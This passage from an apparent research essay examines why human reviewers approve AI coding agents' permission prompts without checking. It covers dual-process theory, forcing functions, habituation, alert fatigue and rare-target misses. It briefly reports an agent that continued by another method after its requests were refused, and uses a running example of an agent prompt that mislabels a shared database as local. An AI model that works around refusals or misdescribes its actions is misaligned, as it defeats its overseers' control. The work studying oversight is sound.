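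Some psychologists think a single process, applied with more or less effort, would explain all of this. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and on their view people under pressure could switch to an easier rule. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's article, argues that the default-interventionist model ends up looking like a single-process theory. Evans and Stanovich reply that reasoned and belief-based answers are associated with activity in different brain regions. They add that most people can explain the reasoning behind a correct answer, while nobody cites belief bias as the reason for a wrong one.

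That reply carries some weight in the theoretical dispute, but it matters little at prompt 43, where both theories predict that approving is easy and checking takes effort. A more practical explanation is that reviewers accept the default because checking isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance results from weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. If they are right, making checks easier could reduce overreliance more than making people stop and think.

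### What interrupts it

The best-supported cue for deliberate checking is a weak feeling of rightness, the sense of confidence that comes with a first answer. Evans and Stanovich report research by Valerie Thompson and others in which people who felt confident in their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it, even on tasks where confidence had no relation to accuracy. Forty-two uneventful approvals make the developer more confident at prompt 43 without making the command any safer, so their confidence is no longer a useful guide to whether the command needs checking.

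Conflict between two pieces of information may also trigger deliberate checking, and brain imaging supports this. In studies that Evans and Stanovich review, the anterior cingulate cortex became active when a believable answer clashed with a logical one, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex became active when people overrode the believable answer.

These results also raise a difficulty, which Wim De Neys, a psychologist who ran some of the studies, has raised most forcefully. If people need slow thinking to work out the logical answer, how can they notice that it conflicts with the intuitive one before slow thinking has begun? He argues that people also reach some logical answers intuitively. *Fast Logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one, and found that the first was often already correct. Gordon Pennycook and others have responded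 by adding a stage to the model. Several fast answers arise together, a monitoring process detects any conflict between them, and the conflict triggers Type 2 processing.

If people can register a conflict quickly and without effort, as this revision suggests, then a good prompt has to show developers both pieces of conflicting information, but it doesn't have to make every developer think carefully. At prompt 43 the developer sees only the word "local", so they have no conflict to detect. If the prompt also printed the server's address beside the description, the developer could notice the mismatch, provided they read both and recognised the address. A flag is a cruder way to create a conflict, since it marks an action as doubtful when everything else about it looks normal.

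There is less evidence that high stakes prompt deliberate checking. Evans and Stanovich expect people to intervene on a default when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine, and they argue that important risks deserve Type 2 thinking. The studies they describe mostly changed the instructions, the time available or the load on memory, not the consequences of an error. High stakes can also prompt a reviewer to check only if the reviewer knows about them, and the developer at prompt 43 believes that they are risking some test records.

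One attempt to trigger deliberation, by making text hard to read, has failed. The difficulty was expected to weaken people's feeling that an answer is right and so make them think again. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter and colleagues, 2007) reported that people given short maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers solved more of them when the font was difficult to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with sixteen attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. The harder fonts only slowed people down slightly, which makes this another case in which people took longer without checking better. The result counts against the hope that any small obstacle will make people think, but it doesn't refute the idea that doubt interrupts a default, because an awkward font may cause irritation instead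 of doubt about the answer.

### Forcing people to think

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on advice from AI, and their study remains one of the most direct tests of the dual-process account.

The analysis covered 199 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and was right about the high-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient, which was clearly visible in the photograph, and suggested replacing a different one.

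Some participants worked without AI. Others received its suggestion with a simple explanation, sometimes along with the system's confidence level. The rest had one of three forcing functions. They made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Each person tried two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each.

| | No AI | AI with simple explanation | AI with forcing function |
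|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** chose the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| **All questions:** chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **All questions:** whole decision correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, forcing functions cut the share of people who followed its suggestion from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share who answered correctly. But people with no AI did much better on these questions than people with AI, with or without forcing functions. For the whole decision, including the replacement, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, but the share who followed the wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

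Forcing functions made no difference to accuracy over all the questions, because people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Since the AI was right three times in four, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a simple explanation and about 67% with a forcing function. If rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the hit rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false-alarm rate from 28% to 33%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.2 with a simple explanation and 0.5 with a forcing function. Participants with a forcing function rejected more advice overall and were slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but they were still poor at it.

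That trade-off could still be worthwhile for reviewing agents, given the harm a wrong approval can do. But the meal questions differed from permission prompts in ways that probably helped. One suggestion in four was wrong, rather than one in sixty, and the photograph contained the evidence against each wrong suggestion.

The experiment supports the dual-process account less directly than it seems to. The three forcing functions did about equally well, though they work differently. One has people choose before they see the AI's suggestion, which gives them an answer of their own to compare it with. Another shows the suggestion only when they click a button, so anyone who never clicks works without AI. The third is a simple 30-second pause, but it also gave people time to study the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues measured decisions, not working memory, so the benefit may have come from seeing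 the evidence before the advice rather than from a switch to Type 2 processing.

The evidence that people dislike forcing functions is also mixed. Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use them often, but those differences could easily be chance. The stronger evidence of dislike is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for any company that judges its prompts by user satisfaction.

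Buçinca and colleagues also looked at need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. With forcing functions, the high group followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time, down from 77%. In the low group the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, correct answers for the whole decision rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. The researchers conclude that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think, and they worry that such designs would widen the gap between the two groups.

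That conclusion may be too strong. Buçinca and colleagues tested the effect within each group, and a significant result in one but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%). Oddly, only the people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less.

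Later studies have tried gentler kinds of cognitive forcing. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of the explanation for an AI suggestion and left them to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, though the results varied with participants' need for cognition and the difficulty of the task. This supports the general idea on new tasks, but explaining only part of a command in a permission prompt is risky, because the omitted part might be the address of the team's server.

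The work closest to agents is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI-generated plans. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Asking both kinds gave no clear advantage and may have done harm.

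These results suggest that what people think about during an interruption matters more than stopping itself. If any interruption were enough to switch on careful thought, both kinds of question should have worked about equally well, and two questions should have worked at least as well as one. Kokje and colleagues (2026), who studied AI advice on whether two photographs show the same face, likewise conclude that no single way of presenting advice suits every use.

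### The theory applied to agents

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that dual-process theory applies to the review of agents. They argue that good oversight requires slow, deliberate thinking, that fast thinking predominates when decisions are routine, and that people don't easily switch between the two mid-task. Agents produce long runs of routine decisions, so Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the system has to help reviewers make the switch.

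They propose several kinds of "strategic friction". Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether and when to see the AI's output. At high-stakes moments, the system could prompt reviewers to state the assumption behind their approval, or require explicit verification before the agent continues.

Recording a view in advance suits a medical diagnosis better than a permission prompt, because the developer at prompt 43 has no opinion about which command should come next. It could work with a narrower question, such as which database the command should touch. The question about assumptions fits well because the approval assumes that the database is local, and it resembles the questions that worked best for Ghosh and colleagues. But people may answer it without checking anything. Evans and Stanovich describe a card puzzle on which only about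 10% of people choose the right cards. Many choose the cards the rule mentions, then justify the choice by citing the logic of the task. A developer could justify an approval in the same way, by typing "local database" without checking.

Mitchell and colleagues also make a broader argument, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. They argue that the more a system does by itself, the more its overseers lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer." This claim differs from the dual-process one, because a developer whose skills are intact can still approve prompt 43 by default. A forced pause would not help a developer who already stops to think at every prompt but may no longer know enough about databases to spot the problem.

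Their position paper contains no measurements of its own. The claim that fast thinking dominates in work with coding agents rests on what they call early evidence from other researchers. Much of the evidence on declining skills concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who approve an agent's actions. The proposals for friction draw largely on studies of AI advice, such as the meal experiment. The argument may still be right, but nobody has yet shown that the proposed friction raises the hit rate of people who review agents over a working day.

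Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and keep track of. This difference is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. They also address the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, replying that people rarely study explanations in detail. The meal experiment supports this reply. When the AI was wrong and the screen showed a simple explanation, only 8% of people chose the right ingredient.

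### Whether the two types exist

Some psychologists reject the division between two types of thinking. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh consider the usual claim that some mental processes are intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful while others are none of these. They argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features themselves are incoherent. Counterexamples are easy to find, such as a developer who types a familiar command intentionally but with almost no effort.

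Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that the theory doesn't need the features to occur together, only a single defining difference between the two types. Evans and Stanovich, who co-wrote the reply, had already said this in 2013. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted passages in which their opponents still described Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding and Type 2 as slow and laborious.

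Melnikoff and Bargh go too far in criticizing the theory's predictions. If Type 2 processing requires working memory, and overriding a default requires Type 2 processing, then giving people something else to remember should produce more default answers. This prediction is testable, and the experiments on belief bias support it. The criticism applies more strongly to how people use the theory in practice. A company that treats a slow approval as a deliberate one, or assumes that a reviewer who is consciously paying attention must be checking, relies on correlations that Melnikoff and Bargh dispute and that Evans and Stanovich do not guarantee.

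Mitchell and colleagues describe the two kinds of thinking in the older way, as fast and automatic or slow and deliberative, but their proposals depend less on that division being correct than their wording suggests. Even if the division turned out to be false, asking reviewers to verify an address before they approve could still work, because they would then have seen the address.

### Predictions that could fail

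The account would be easier to trust if it had passed tests on people reviewing agents. Researchers could run several such tests with planted commands like those Anthropic used.

If reviewers approve by default and need working memory to override that default, then giving them something to remember while they work should make them approve more harmful actions without making them refuse more harmless ones. If they started refusing at random, or if nothing changed, that would be evidence against this account.

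A prompt with a visible contradiction, such as the word "local" beside the address of a shared server, should slow reviewers down even when they approve it. If those approvals are as quick as any others, either reviewers are not reading the prompt or contradictions do not interrupt them.

A forced pause is supposed to work by giving reviewers time for Type 2 processing. If it does, making them remember a string of digits during the pause should remove most of the benefit. If the benefit survived, it would have to come from something else, such as longer exposure to the evidence.

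If reviewers are approving requests out of habit, an unfamiliar kind of request late in a session should bring back some of the care they showed at the start, because they have no practised response to it. If fatigue is the cause, they would be just as careless with the new request as with the old ones.

The theory's most important prediction for designers is that forcing functions may become less effective with repetition. In the theory, practice makes a demanding task automatic, so a question that makes a developer think at the first prompt may get a reflexive answer by the fiftieth. Participants in the meal experiment answered only twelve scored questions with each design, too few to test this.

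## Other explanations: the cost of checking, repetition and rare errors

The developer at prompt 43 may have decided that opening the settings file isn't worth half a minute. Or the prompt may look so much like the previous 42 that the developer barely notices it. Or the developer may have stopped expecting harmful actions after seeing none all afternoon. None of these explanations assumes two types of thinking, though each can be combined with them. They also suggest different remedies. Making checks easier would help in the first case, varying the prompts in the second, and exposing reviewers to harmful actions more often in the third.

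### When a check pays

Most checks find nothing, and all of them take time. On average, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the check finds the harm, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes half a minute and finds half of the harmful actions, and that each one found saves four hours of repairs. Then d is 0.5, L is 240 minutes and c is 0.5 minutes:

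| Chance of harm (p) | Average saving (p × d × L) | Cost (c) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 minutes | 0.5 minutes | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Yes |

Checking breaks even when one action in 240 is harmful. In the coding session, one action in sixty is harmful, so checking every prompt would take half an hour and save two hours on average. A developer who skips the checks is making a mistake even if they care only about their own time.

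But the developer doesn't know p and can't estimate it well from their experience so far. If one prompt in sixty is harmful, a run of forty-two harmless ones happens about half the time. The developer would need a run of roughly 720 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 240. They would also have to know that all 720 were harmless, which they can't if they approved them without looking.

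Some kinds of action are riskier than others, so an average rate can also mislead. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that all the harmful ones are among the sixth of prompts that change stored data. In that group, the chance of harm is 0.6% and a check saves 0.72 minutes on average, so only there does checking save more time than it takes. A developer who approves the other five-sixths of prompts without checking them may be reviewing sensibly.

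The quality of the check matters as much as the risk. A reviewer cannot learn from rereading "Reset local test database" that the database is shared, so d is zero and no loss is large enough to make the rereading worthwhile. If the prompt displayed the database's address, a check might take three seconds and would be worthwhile even if only one action in 2,400 were harmful.

L can also be smaller than it looks, because an agent may do the same damage another way after a reviewer refuses an action. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another method. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had set.

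### Do reviewers weigh the cost?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost explanation in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

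People who saw only the suggestion followed wrong ones more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The cost explanation predicts this, since larger mazes take more work to check. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most effort, but made no clear difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had predicted that it would also help in the medium mazes, but they found no clear effect and suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but the theory can fit almost any result if researchers judge how hard a task is only after seeing how people did.

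The form of the explanation mattered too. Directions written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the fifteen participants followed a wrong suggestion. That result is encouraging for designers, but it isn't evidence that people weigh the effort of checking, because the blue line made errors obvious with hardly any effort.

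The fourth experiment was the better test of whether people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, because it changed only the money and not how hard the suggestions were to check. In it, 114 people earned either one cent or fifty cents for each maze they got right, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was fifty cents. People evidently can check more carefully when they earn more for being right, at least when the AI is wrong one time in five and they know what a mistake will cost them.

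Practitioners' accounts of permission prompts also fit the inequality fairly well. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where L is large, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests, where p is probably higher. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make deletions recoverable, which reduces L.

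One interviewee complained that using an agent stops being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing and just test the result at the end. A deadline raises c because the developer has less time to spare for checking.

These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities. An experiment that observed behavior is harder to reconcile with the cost explanation. Salerno and colleagues describe this experiment, by a researcher named Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could set standing rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Yet people explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. Someone who expects to skip the checks gains nothing by asking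 for the prompts. Perhaps the participants overestimated how carefully they would look later, when each prompt was holding up their work.

The cost explanation and the dual-process account are compatible. Weighing the costs could determine whether Type 2 processing starts. In the default-interventionist model, a high expected benefit from checking would then be one more thing that interrupts the default. The weighing would have to be quick, because deliberating for a minute over whether to make a half-minute check would save no time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as partly subconscious. They also suggest that forcing functions work by changing costs. For example, a compulsory 30-second wait removes most of the time a person would save by skipping the check.

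### When someone else pays for the mistake

The result of the inequality depends on whose losses count. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the developer would lose four hours, checking saves the developer 0.12 minutes on average but takes half a minute, so the developer does better by skipping it. If ten colleagues would also lose four hours each from the same mistake, the total loss is 2,640 minutes. The check then saves the team 1.32 minutes on average, more than twice the time it takes.

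Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides. It can make rubber-stamping rational for a reviewer even when their employer, colleagues or customers would want the check. Telling this reviewer to think harder may achieve little, because they have already thought about it and reasoned correctly about their own interests. A company could instead make the check quicker, give reviewers time for it that doesn't count against their deadlines, or make them answerable for what they miss. But a reviewer who is penalized for every miss and never for delays will refuse too many actions.

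Even a reviewer who counts everyone's losses can go wrong by relying on averages. In the inequality, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 240 minutes counts the same as losing about fifteen seconds for certain. That is reasonable for delays, which average out over many prompts, but not when a single mistake could close the business.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from studies of security warnings on computers and phones.

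Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and their colleagues at Brigham Young University used brain scanners to study how people habituate to security warnings. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes the abstract of an early study, which reports a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second exposure to a warning. The drop doesn't by itself show that people had become careless, because people need less visual effort to take in any picture they have seen before.

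Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In their first experiment, 15 people in a scanner looked at 40 security warnings, four times each per day for five consecutive days, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Each day also included new pictures, so the researchers could separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness.

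Half of the warnings were polymorphic, so their appearance changed each time. They might have a red background, gain a symbol, jiggle or zoom in. Attention to these warnings fell more slowly than attention to the others.

The second experiment measured the behavior of 102 students using an app store that the researchers had built. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions and knew they could lose their course credit if they approved too many such apps.

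| | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-looking warning** | 87% | 55% |
| **Changing warning** | 87% | 76% |

Rarity can't explain the fall, because 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission. The effort of heeding the warnings could explain some of it. Rejecting an app meant finding another one, and the students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But students in both groups could learn that. The researchers assigned the groups at random and varied only how the warnings looked, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that repetition itself makes people less careful. The 11-point fall in the other group may have had any of several causes.

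The analysis covered only the risky apps, so it gives hit rates but not false-alarm rates (how often students rejected safe apps). A changing warning might have made students more reluctant to install any app, and some of the gap would then reflect that reluctance rather than closer attention to the permissions. The evidence that rest helps is also weaker here than in the scanner study. The odds that a student rejected a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test.

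The students saw about 71 warnings each in three weeks, while the developer in the coding session sees sixty prompts in an afternoon. Earlier work that Vance and colleagues summarise suggests that people can miss changes at such a fast pace. In one study, people clicked through a rapid series of identical dialogs, and only 14% noticed immediately when the message changed. The developer at prompt 43 is in much the same position, since the prompt looks like the others and only the words are new.

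Changing how prompts look would probably help developers notice them, but it can't supply missing evidence. If a prompt wrongly labels a database "local test database", adding movement and a red background doesn't correct the label. The benefit may also fade if every prompt uses these effects, although it lasted three weeks in the app store.

Vance and colleagues explain their results with a "dual-process theory" from 1970, which is different from the theory of Type 1 and Type 2 processing that shares its name. The 1970 theory describes two opposing responses to repeated stimuli: habituation, which weakens a reaction, and sensitization, which strengthens it. Neither is slow, deliberate thought. Habituation can still be part of an account based on Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because a cue has to register before it can interrupt a default, and a person who has stopped seeing the prompt won't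 notice a contradiction in it.

### Reminders in the clinic

Doctors and nurses receive far more alerts than the students did, and they override between 49% and 96% of them, according to research cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. People usually blame alert fatigue, a term that Ancker and colleagues say covers two ideas. In desensitization, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. In overload, they receive too much information to pick out what matters.

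They compared the two using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so any further decline would have been hard to detect.

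The results on reminders supported the overload explanation. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for the rest. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. General workload, measured by the total number of patients or visits, made no difference to acceptance.

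Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by tracking how often clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65 followed that pattern, and its acceptance may have declined because more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season.

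This result counts against the view that habituation explains all careless approvals, but six reminders are not many. The clinicians also received about 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one with the same layout may have seemed familiar from its first day. Ancker and colleagues mention a randomized study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

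The finding about repeats also fits both explanations. Ancker and colleagues treat repeated reminders as uninformative and therefore part of the overload, but a clinician who is habituating would ignore repeats too. The clinician may also have been right the first time. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode later copies of it for the same patient 88% of the time, which is correct if the patient has a standing reason to refuse the vaccine. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were mistakes.

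Timing may also matter. Most of these reminders appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a set of interviews published in 2026, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record to do something else. A developer waiting for tests to pass has a similar reason to dismiss a prompt, even if it is the first of the day.

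A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, combines these ideas with dual-process theory, describing alert fatigue as a shift from deliberate (System 2) to automatic (System 1) thinking when there are many alerts. The review credits a dual-process model to Ancker and colleagues, but their 2017 paper has no such model, and its data can't show how the clinicians were thinking. Overload fits the theory well enough, because working memory is limited, but the figures would be the same if busy clinicians chose which reminders were worth their time.

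### Reliable machines and rare targets

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on reliable automation. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

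After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had changing reliability. This suggests that people stop monitoring a machine once its behaviour becomes predictable. It does not show that people miss failures because they are rare, since the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor.

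When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This counts against the rarity of failures as a complete explanation and supports the idea that people check less when checking means neglecting other work. A developer who only watches the agent may catch far more errors, but the agent then saves them much less time.

Stronger evidence on rarity comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with mammograms,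 driving hazards and simple letters.

Two changes seem to make people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hit rates and false-alarm rates both fall as targets become rare, which indicates that people change their criterion for reporting one. Vision researchers call the new criterion conservative because the searcher is reluctant to report a target, but the same shift makes a reviewer of agent actions lenient, since reporting a target means refusing an action. People also stop searching sooner and look at fewer of the objects in each picture, which Cox (2026) describes as a lower threshold for quitting in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Stopping sooner could reduce sensitivity too, because the searcher has seen less of the evidence.

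An invented case shows why a shift of criterion isn't always foolish. Suppose that a screener catches 93% of weapons and wrongly stops 7% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of about 3. If the screener then becomes more lenient without losing any sensitivity, so that they catch only 70%, their false-alarm rate falls to 0.8%. In 1,000 bags, ten of which contain weapons:

| | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
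|---|---|---|
| **Original criterion** | about 1 | about 69 |
| **More lenient criterion** | 3 | about 8 |

The lenient screener makes far fewer mistakes in total, so leniency would be the better policy for spotting typing errors. It is the wrong policy for weapons, because missing two more weapons is far worse than making sixty needless searches.

Repetition may produce part of the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get used to making the same response and begin to answer "absent" too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty answers of this kind, which people corrected when they had the chance. A developer who clicks "allow" for the fifty-ninth time may also realise the mistake a second later, but that helps only if the command has not yet run.

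Other misses are harder to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that helped people detect more rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Since slower responses didn't help, a forced pause may not stop reviewers from rubber-stamping.

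A type of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. If the pattern holds for reviewing agents' actions, though, a reviewer who often refuses unwanted edits could still miss the one command that deletes a shared database.

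It is uncertain how far any of this applies to permission prompts. A viewer can find a tool in a cluttered picture by looking, but the harm at prompt 43 is in a file that isn't on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also distinguishes watching for brief signals from searching an image that stays until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt is like the image because it stays on screen until the reviewer responds. Someone watching an agent's run is looking for brief signals and may miss a harmful action by glancing away.

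Cox examines whether feedback explains the difference between the low-prevalence effect and an opposite effect, in which people who see fewer real targets start to count borderline cases as targets. Developers often get no feedback on their approvals until something breaks, so their criterion for what counts as an error might not shift as it does in the laboratory.

Explaining the low-prevalence effect doesn't require two types of thinking, since a single process could adjust its criterion for reporting a target to how often targets appear. In the dual-process account, a long run without targets would make "nothing here" the default answer and make it feel right, so people would rarely go on to search deliberately.

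### Planting threats in luggage

Airports use threat image projection to make threats seem less rare. The software adds an artificial picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. This lets the airport measure hit rates during ordinary work, and planted commands could do the same for people who review agents' actions. The artificial threats are also supposed to keep screeners alert, because screeners see them far more often than real ones.

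Laboratory evidence partly supports this. The one remedy that worked for Wolfe and others also combined frequent targets with feedback, but it increased false alarms. In letter-search experiments, planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the planted letter. This suggests that planting obvious deletions among an agent's actions would do little to help reviewers notice stolen passwords. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into mammogram screening gave no better sensitivity than having a second person read each image.

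Planted threats can also give reviewers a separate reason to check. An artificial weapon can't hurt anyone, but a screener can be penalized for missing one. Suppose a company plants one harmful action in every sixty prompts and requires 90 minutes of retraining for each one a reviewer misses. With d at 0.5, a half-minute check saves an average of 0.75 minutes of retraining, so checking saves time overall even if the agent never makes a mistake of its own. Any improvement could therefore come from this incentive rather than from a change in what the reviewer expects to see.

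### What would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence on agents fits several explanations. For example, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They could have habituated, learned that danger was rare, decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or settled into approving by default.

Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. Halving the number of prompts while keeping the same share of harmful ones should help a reviewer who is habituating, but not one who is responding only to rarity. A night's rest should have the same effect. Making harmful actions more common among prompts that all look alike should help the reviewer who is responding only to rarity, but not the one who is habituating.

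Raising the stakes is a less decisive test, because rarity and reward both affect search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than other targets, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. The dual-process account is the hardest to test this way, because it is compatible with an improvement in every column. It would need the working memory tests described earlier.

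The predictions below assume that only one condition changes and that the reviewer has had time to notice it.

| | Stakes rise | Prompts get fewer, with the same share harmful | Harmful actions get commoner | The reviewer rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of checking** | More checks, if the reviewer would bear the loss | No change, unless time pressure eases | More checks | No change, unless tiredness made checking harder |
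| **Repetition** | No change if the prompts look the same | Attention declines more slowly | Little change if the prompts look the same | Attention partly recovers |
| **Rarity** | Some improvement, but less than from commoner harm | No change | More harmful actions refused, and more harmless ones | No change |
| **Dual-process account** | More deliberate checking | More deliberate checking, as approving becomes less automatic | More deliberate checking, as approving feels less certain | More deliberate checking, if tiredness was limiting working memory |
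| **Tested on agent review?** | Only by asking: practitioners say they take more care over risky requests | Only indirectly: Anthropic's testers refused more early in a session | No | No |

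## When people check carefully and still miss the error

People often work hard at a check and still miss the error. This contradicts the fourth premise of the dual-process account, that a reviewer who stops to deliberate will find the fault. Cognitive forcing functions depend on that premise, because making people think is useless if they don't find the error.

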